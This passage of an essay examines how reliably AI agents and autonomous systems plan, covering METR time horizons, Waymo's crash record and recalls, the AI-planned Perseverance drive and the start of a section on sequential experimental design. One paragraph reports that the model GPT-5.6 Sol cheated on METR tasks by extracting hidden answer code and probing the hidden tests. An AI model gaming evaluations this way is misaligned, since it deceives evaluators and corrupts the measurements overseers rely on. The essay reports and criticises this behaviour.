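Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

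chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*T*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *T*, the formula gives one half. Halving the task's length multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by e^*β*. In METR's original tests *β* averaged roughly 0.6, so halving the length multiplied the odds by about 1.8. With that slope, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would complete 65% of five-hour tasks and 35% of twenty-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about two hours.

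The agent runs its code and corrects it as it works, so a 12-hour time horizon does not mean that it could write out 12 hours of correct steps in advance.

METR's task times are also based on professionals who have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project beforehand, like a new hire or freelancer. METR thinks these times probably overstate how long an expert would take. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 12-hour task would take a little over an hour.

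The table shows how the estimates have grown. The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 recalculation. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from a separate METR evaluation (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
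|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |

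### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained to show where its limit was. Lee points out that the interval around the model's estimate is too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

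METR had already tried to add harder tasks in January 2026, when it enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. However, it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest, so any error in those estimates directly affects the horizon of the best models. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

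The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger collection, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the original ones.

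METR changed its testing software at the same time and compared the two versions on the original tasks. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes were well inside the confidence intervals. But two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored significantly better with the old software, which is some evidence that the software affected their scores.

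When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's result for Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

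| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks most useful for estimating the horizon. The resulting interval extends past five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from the long-term trend and from other test scores supplied by OpenAI that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

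For safety-relevant work, it makes sense to count cheating as failure. If an inspection robot marked a gauge as read without visiting it, an automatic check of the log might pass the patrol while a leak went unreported. The 11.3-hour figure may still understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

### From 50% to 99%

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance, and that METR's graph covers only software. METR also estimates horizons at 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

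Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam gives it an 80% horizon of four hours. The table extrapolates both models' figures to 99% in three ways. The constant-hazard estimate uses only the 50% figure. METR's curve and the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to fall with task length, each pass through both the 50% and 80% figures.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
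|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 16 hours (lower bound) |
| 80% horizon | 27 minutes | About 4 hours |
| 99% horizon with a constant hazard | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% horizon with METR's curve | 7 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99% horizon with a Weibull curve | 2 seconds | 5 minutes |

The 99% values are calculated rather than measured, and they are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview were three hours instead of four, its 99% horizon under the Weibull curve would be just under two minutes.

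The lower bound on the 50% horizon also doesn't give a lower bound on the 99% horizon. Suppose the true 50% horizon is 32 hours and the 80% horizon is still four hours. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon would double to 28 minutes. Under the Weibull curve, it would fall to about 50 seconds, because success would decline more gradually with task length, and a more gradual curve has to start falling earlier to pass through the same 80% point.

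Even 14 minutes is less than 2% of 16 hours. The 14 minutes is also how long the work would take a person, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working five times as fast would finish that work in under three minutes, and a supervisor who wanted to check at least that often would have very little time for anything else.

METR gives several reasons for not estimating a 99% horizon. The estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are harder to design. It is also harder to measure reliably how long people take to complete them. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible or wrongly scored, even a perfect agent would succeed only 99% of the time. This is a practical concern. The January revision removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions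 of another 40, usually because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or opportunities to cheat.

METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%, because those two trends have been very similar. That may be right over several years, but Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% without a clear gain at 80%, where its horizon was 27 minutes. An operator therefore can't assume that an upgrade has made short jobs safer.

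### Results from real research work

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for the work their own staff give to agents. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

They seem to have done much less for shorter, more reliable work. Two success rates determine METR's curve if we assign a single typical length to the tasks in each group, here 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. The table shows the results from that curve.

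| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes | 31 seconds |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 8 seconds |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved. The 99% horizon shrank by three-quarters, even though agents had improved in both groups of tasks. Agents are very unlikely to have become worse at half-minute tasks. More likely, success rates on tasks lasting hours contain almost no information about reliability on tasks lasting seconds. The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October.

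Naam estimates a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI, about 16 minutes, after raising the company's own estimate to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools. He puts Google's at about nine minutes. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

Naam compares these figures with the horizons expected from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could arise because METR bases its task times on people who don't know the project. But even if specialists are ten times faster, the expected horizons would still be three or four times too long. Real research requests are also messier than benchmark tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and also when people judged the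 whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

METR tested this more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models had made some progress on this task, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

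Training may explain some of the difference. Reinforcement learning works well when software can check an answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when people disagree about what success means or when the result takes months to appear. Choosing which experiment to run next has both difficulties, and choosing an investment can too. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

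### Do other kinds of task show the same trend?

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method beyond METR's own software and research tasks, using published test results and estimates of how long each task would take a person. The horizons are now out of date, but the comparison still shows how uneven progress can be across domains.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Rate of growth |
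|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through web pages and screens | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, using data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving software | Based on time between failures | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

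The driving measure doubles about every 20 months, so a tenfold improvement would take about five and a half years. Software results typically double every four months, and at that rate a tenfold improvement would take 13 months. METR used a different method for driving, so the comparison is only approximate, but it is a reason not to apply the software trend to machines that move.

In computer use, poor execution can limit how far a planner gets. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of failures on its benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. However, horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's text and structure directly, so inaccurate clicks may not be the whole explanation.

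Length may make a task harder mainly when it adds reasoning steps that depend on one another. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suggests that a longer video doesn't require proportionally more reasoning steps, since a question may depend on the same few moments however long the video is. Answering a question about an hour of footage can therefore take fewer dependent steps than ten minutes of debugging.

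The whole comparison has several weaknesses. Many of the benchmarks had no data on how long people took to do the tasks. When a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed that success rates fell with task length at the same rate as in its own software tests, which can produce large errors. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

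### What the tests leave out for physical and financial tasks

METR's original paper listed ways its tasks differ from real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the list in arguing that the results are almost no evidence of how soon AI will replace human workers. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group. Still, the growth in scores under fixed rules is evidence that agents have improved at software. The differences METR listed matter more when someone uses the scores to judge how well AI can plan for a robot, a laboratory or an investment fund.

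Very few of METR's tasks can be ruined by a single mistake. A coding agent can usually run a test, see it fail and fix the program, and METR counts the task as a success if the final version works. If most of an agent's successes include a few repaired errors, its software horizon will overstate how long it can work where such errors can't be undone, as is sometimes true for a robot. A success rate for whole tasks doesn't show how many errors the agent repaired.

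METR's tasks also rarely require an agent to make good use of a limited resource. In a laboratory, each experiment uses up material and time that the next one may need. An agent that needed thirty trials to reach the right answer would still succeed on a benchmark, but it would run out of sample if a chemist had only enough for ten.

None of the tasks in the original paper involved other independent agents. A delivery robot has to share a corridor with people who may or may not step aside, and a large order to buy shares can raise their price before the order is complete. In such settings, the planner has to predict how others will respond to its actions, and a wrong prediction can ruin a plan that would have worked in a static test.

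The METR figures also apply only to language-model agents, not to classical planners that compute a vehicle's route or learned world models that predict where the vehicle will be after each movement. Engineers have to test these systems under the road conditions, sensor faults and speeds they will meet in use, because a language model's coding score doesn't measure how fast position error grows.

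Automatic scoring is perhaps hardest to reproduce in finance. Software can check a program within seconds, so METR can run the same task six times and measure how often the agent succeeds. An investment plan may take years to show a result. A profit could come from good planning or from a rising market, and repeating the plan later would test it under different conditions.

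## Why must a vehicle plan ahead, and what happens when the plan is wrong?

A vehicle has to plan ahead because it can't stop instantly. A car on a motorway needs about 90 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so it must act on a prediction of where other cars will be in several seconds. If the prediction is wrong, the car can usually slow down and plan again, but a ship, an aircraft or a rover on another planet may not be able to.

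### Three plans at once

An autonomous car usually follows three nested plans. The *route* is the list of roads to the destination, which software finds by searching a map. It covers minutes or hours. A *manoeuvre* is a choice such as changing lane or waiting for a cyclist to pass, and it covers perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. The *trajectory* is the exact path for the next few seconds, with a position and speed for each fraction of a second. The planner recomputes the trajectory several times a second, which is called receding-horizon planning.

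The route, manoeuvre and trajectory plans have to fit together. Suppose the route leaves the motorway in 800 metres. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), the car has about 27 seconds to reach the exit lane. A trajectory planner that plans only eight seconds ahead doesn't account for the exit until it is 240 metres away, and by then a line of lorries may fill the lane. The manoeuvre planner has to start searching for a gap much earlier. If it finds none, the car should drive on and compute a new route, because missing the exit adds a few minutes to the trip, while a late swerve could cause a crash.

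### How far ahead is far enough?

At the very least, a car has to look as far ahead as it needs to stop. At speed *v*, with reaction time *r* and braking deceleration *a*, it travels

stopping distance = *vr* + *v*²/(2*a*)

and takes *r* + *v*/*a* seconds to do so. At 30 m/s, a car that reacts in half a second covers 15 metres before it starts to brake. Braking hard, at 6 m/s², takes another 75 metres. It therefore needs 90 metres and 5.5 seconds. On a slippery road it may manage only 3 m/s², and then it needs 165 metres and 10.5 seconds.

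Predictions about other drivers get worse over those seconds. If the planner misjudges another car's acceleration by *d*, its prediction of that car's position after *t* seconds is wrong by ½*dt*². A driver easing off the accelerator causes an error of roughly 0.5 m/s², which makes the predicted position wrong by 0.25 metres after one second and by 16 metres, more than three car lengths, after eight.

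| Speed and braking | Distance to stop | Time to stop | Prediction error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, hard braking (6 m/s²) | 90 m | 5.5 s | 7.6 m |
| 30 m/s, weak braking (3 m/s²) | 165 m | 10.5 s | 27.6 m |
| 15 m/s, hard braking | 26 m | 3 s | 2.3 m |
| 15 m/s, weak braking | 45 m | 5.5 s | 7.6 m |

A planner with too short a horizon can't stop in time. If it looks only two seconds ahead at 30 m/s, it won't respond to a stationary lorry more than 60 metres away. Even with hard braking from that distance, the car would hit the lorry at 19 m/s, or nearly 70 km/h. If the horizon is too long, the planner relies on guesses. It may pull out into a gap that closes before the car gets there, or wait at a junction forever because at least one of its predicted futures always contains a collision.

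Replanning eases this conflict. If the planner measures the other car's position and speed every half second, the same misjudgement adds only about six centimetres of error between measurements. But replanning does not shorten the stopping distance, and it can't undo a decision to overtake once the car is alongside a lorry with oncoming traffic.

Slowing down helps more. Halving the speed from 30 to 15 m/s cuts the hard-braking distance from 90 metres to 26. The vehicle also doesn't have to predict as far ahead, so the prediction error falls from 7.6 metres to 2.3.

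For some decisions, the planner can also use a limit instead of a forecast. To choose a following distance, it has to estimate how hard the car in front could brake, but it doesn't have to predict whether that car will brake. Suppose the car in front is also travelling at 30 m/s and could brake at 6 m/s², which would stop it in 75 metres. A car behind with equally good brakes needs a gap of 15 metres to cover its reaction time. If the car behind can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 90 metres.

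A vehicle's forecast does not cover hazards that are still out of sight. In January 2026 a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo's account, reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. With a half-second reaction and hard braking, a car at 17 mph needs about 8.6 metres to stop. If a child appears closer than that, braking can prevent a collision only if the car was already going more slowly. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 28 January, titled *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*.

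### Why recorded drives are a poor test

The cheapest way to test a driving planner is to compare it with recordings of human drivers. The program receives a recorded situation and proposes a trajectory, and the tester measures how far that trajectory is from the one the human driver took. Researchers call this an open-loop test because the program's choices don't affect the situations it receives next. If it steers slightly towards the kerb, the next recorded situation still shows the car in the middle of its lane. The test therefore misses the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell described in imitation learning. It also penalises a program that passes a cyclist safely but two seconds later than the human did.

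In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the program directs, and the program has to deal with the result. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) showed in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. They used nuPlan, which combines recorded city driving with a simulator and scores planners out of 100.

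One of their planners was a small neural network that received only the centre line of its lane and the car's own recent motion. It had no information about other vehicles, yet it scored 86 on the open-loop test, better than the more elaborate learned planners in the comparison. In closed-loop simulation with traffic that reacted to the car, it scored 54.

Their second planner followed hand-written rules. It generated 15 candidate trajectories, simulated each for four seconds assuming other vehicles would keep their current speed, and chose the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that one led to an at-fault collision within two seconds, the planner braked. It scored 92 in closed-loop simulation and 42 on the open-loop test.

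The researchers then combined the two, keeping the rule-based trajectory for the first two seconds and letting the neural network adjust the rest. The open-loop score doubled to 84, but the closed-loop score stayed the same because the car always replanned before it reached the adjusted part. In these tests, matching human driving more closely several seconds ahead did not make the car drive better. The combined planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

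Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch with *Bench2Drive*, which tests systems that drive from camera images on 220 short simulated routes. Of two systems, UniAD and TCP, UniAD stayed closer to the recorded trajectories, with an average error of 0.73 metres against 1.70, but it completed only about half as many routes. Ranking them by open-loop error would therefore have put the worse driving system first. The systems also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show why TCP drove better.

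Researchers have more recently tried to get the benefits of closed-loop testing with fewer resources. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) start from real recordings and generate images of what the car would have seen from slightly different positions, angles and speeds. They also test the planner from those positions, giving most weight to the ones its own driving would probably have led to. This shows whether the planner can recover from a small error. Their scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

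Closed-loop simulation has its own weaknesses. The other drivers either replay a recording, so they do not react to the car under test, or follow simple rules that real drivers break. The runs are also short. A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds, long enough to test a lane change but not a journey or a fleet's full day of work.

### The record on real roads

Waymo's taxis have a much longer record. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas. The figures include every crash of each type, whoever was at fault.

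| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human rates come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, with more weight on the districts where the taxis drive most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported, but does not adjust the rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes its own results in those two categories look slightly worse than they are.

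The hazard rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles means one crash every 1.5 million miles, or about a 1 in 150,000 chance on a ten-mile trip. A fleet that drives three million miles a week would still average two injury crashes a week.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion using data from an earlier period. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Deciding which crashes count takes judgement, and the abstract of the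 study, *Rise of the machines*, describes this method as unsustainable as fleets grow.

The human drivers in both comparisons include people who were drunk or tired, so the results don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, and its cities get little or no snow. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result.

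Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. For planning, the most important omission is freeways, where stopping distances are longest. Motor1 reports at least 13 incidents in which Waymo's cars drove onto closed stretches of freeway. According to NHTSA's recall filing, Waymo took its cars off freeways, began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and started returning the cars to freeways on 25 June. But AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November.

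The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then barred the cars from its freeways and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US. Waymo says that none of the closed-lane events behind its November recall caused a collision or an injury. The events would therefore not have appeared in the crash figures even if those figures had covered freeways.

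### When a cautious choice goes wrong later

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped, or slowed down to stop, and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August had changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so it sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus.

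The feature existed before the August release but had not caused this behaviour, so a change to the predictions made a previously harmless rule dangerous. The change affected 3,067 vehicles because they all ran the same software. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo had updated every car by 17 November and knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car but does not steer it, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, notes that five other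 vehicles also passed the bus. Asking a person seemed careful, but it made the car's plan depend on that person's answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

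A car that replans from what its sensors currently detect can also lose track of an instruction that still applies. In May 2026 a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. AutoSpies, summarising the recall filing, says that the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times also reports that the collision followed after the car's view of the officer was briefly blocked. Replanning keeps a vehicle from relying on old predictions, but the planner still has to store instructions that remain in force.

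Slowing down without stopping can also fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but did not stop. A lower speed normally gives a planner more time, but driving slowly into deep water can still lead to loss of control. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where fast roads were likely to flood.

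The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how a rule that is sensible for one car can fail when a whole fleet follows it. The power cut left nearly a third of the city without electricity and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some stood in the road until they received a reply.

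Delays can build up quickly when cars request help faster than assistants can answer. In a hypothetical example, 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, almost nobody waits. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, even though the requests are just as reasonable and the assistants work just as fast. After half an hour, a car that joins the queue has to wait 15 minutes.

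*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis blocked others. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and its remote assistants treat each car separately. Waymo suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over, then returned them to its depots in groups. It also began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they would hesitate less at unlit traffic lights.

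Testing single cars at single junctions would probably not have revealed this. Multiplying per-step reliabilities for many cars assumes that trouble for one car doesn't make trouble for another more likely, and here it did. The crash figures don't include it either, since a car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything counts as safe.

### Driving on Mars

A remote assistant would be far too slow to help a Mars rover, because a radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, as Buntz (2026) notes in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. Engineers therefore plan a whole drive, transmit it, and learn later what happened. They draw the route as a series of *waypoints*, which are fixed locations, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions.

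On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed waypoints that an AI model had chosen. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the test with Anthropic, using Anthropic's Claude models. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude used satellite images of Mars and ground-slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path around the hazards. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, checked its draft for flaws and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

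JPL's engineers reviewed the result and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one place the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The rover's ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the satellite pictures did. The engineers divided that part of the route more finely.

They also ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands would work with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's expected positions and predicted hazards along the way. But a simulation can predict only the hazards that its model of the ground contains. If the sand is softer than the model assumes, the rover could sink in a place where the simulation showed it driving across safely.

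The rover did the short-range planning itself. Its navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints but can't see far ahead. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows it building a height map during the second drive and comparing several possible paths from moment to moment. The waypoints were an open-loop plan because nobody on Earth could change them in time, but the rover drove between them in a closed loop.

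Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. The second drive took two and a half hours, an average of 1.6 metres a minute. With a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, the rover would cover about 65 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply. At this speed, the onboard system can stop the rover at a rock, but nobody on Earth could react in time to prevent a mistake they had just noticed.

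Two successful drives show that the method can work, but not how often. A planner that failed on three drives in ten would still succeed twice in a row about half the time. At the 95% confidence level, two successes out of two are consistent with a success rate as low as 22%. Counting the roughly 46 ten-metre segments separately gives a lower limit of about 94% per segment, if failures are independent. At 94% per segment, the rover would almost never complete a one-kilometre drive, the scale JPL hopes to plan with such tools.

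The actual reliability was probably much higher than these lower limits, but it was the reliability of the whole process, in which engineers corrected the route, a simulation checked it and AutoNav handled the obstacles. JPL did not also send the rover along the uncorrected route or a human-planned route over the same ground, so the drives can't show how well Claude's plan would have worked without corrections or how it compares with a human plan. The engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time is a forecast, and it comes from Anthropic's own account.

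The caution is reasonable given what happened to an earlier rover. In 2009 Spirit sank into soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. It could still use its instruments for a time, but it ran on solar power and couldn't move to a slope that would tilt its panels towards the low winter sun. It stopped transmitting in March 2010. The drive into the sand was irreversible, and nothing visible to the rover had distinguished that ground from the rest.

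### Where stopping is not safe

A rover can usually stop and wait for days when it is unclear whether the ground ahead is safe. Most vehicles have less time, and some cannot stop safely at all. A planning error that would only delay a rover can therefore destroy another vehicle.

| Vehicle | Can it stop safely? | What a planner has to keep available |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Usually, within seconds, but not on a railway crossing or in a fast lane | Enough clear road to stop, and preferably a place to pull over |
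| Large ship | Only over several kilometres, after which it drifts | Open water in the direction of drift, or a depth where it can anchor |
| Aeroplane | Not in the air | A place to land, and enough fuel or height to reach it |
| Spacecraft | It keeps moving, but can often suspend its work | Power, contact with Earth and time before the next critical manoeuvre |

Stopping is the standard response to a failure in a driverless car. Under the industry definition that NTSB quotes, a car that drives itself without supervision in specified conditions is expected to handle its own failures and come to a safe stop. The evidence on rear-end collisions is fairly reassuring. *Rise of the machines* found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The driverless taxis that stopped in San Francisco were a danger mainly to people who needed the road,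 such as ambulance crews.

Ships need a much longer planning horizon. Under the International Maritime Organization's manoeuvring standards, a ship that puts its engines full astern at full speed should normally stop within 15 ship lengths, which is 4.5 kilometres for a ship 300 metres long. A planner that detects a fishing boat two kilometres ahead has to steer, in a direction that leaves the boat room to turn as well. Even after the ship stops, wind and current can carry it onto rocks.

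A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so its fallback is to land somewhere else. Before take-off, airlines choose an alternative airport and load enough fuel to reach it. That airport has to stay within range throughout the flight. If an automated planner uses the reserve fuel to fly round a storm, the detour causes no immediate harm, but the aircraft may have nowhere to land if the destination closes an hour later. A runtime-assurance monitor therefore has to act while the aircraft can still reach the alternative airport.

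Spacecraft in open space can often fall back on safe mode, in which they shut down everything they don't need, turn their solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions. This works during months of cruising, but not during a landing. Perseverance took about seven minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground. Even when Mars is closest, a signal takes four minutes each way, so a correction from Earth would arrive after the rover had landed or crashed.

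## Why must experiments be planned in sequence, and what does a bad sequence cost?

Researchers plan experiments in sequence because what they learn from each one affects which is worth doing next. A bad sequence wastes samples and time, and in some laboratories it can start a fire if the wrong step is done at the wrong moment. It can also produce a false finding that researchers treat as settled and base months of later work on.

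Statisticians call this kind of planning *sequential experimental design*. An experiment mostly changes the information the planner has, unlike the inspection robot's actions, which mostly change its location. An early experiment may therefore be worth doing only because it makes a later one informative.

A *batch design* is an open-loop plan because it fixes every experiment before the first result arrives. A *greedy design* is closed-loop because it uses all the results so far, but it picks the best next experiment without considering the ones after it. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, notes that greedy design is simple to program and works even when the number of experiments is unknown. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) shows that batch and greedy designs generally perform worse than a design that accounts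 for the whole series.

### How much will an experiment teach?

To compare experiments, a planner needs a measure of what each is likely to teach. The usual measure starts from *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible answer. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a 90% chance, and zero when the answer is certain. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, written here in bits:

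expected information gain = average of log₂[*p*(*y* | *θ*, *ξ*) / *p*(*y* | *ξ*)]

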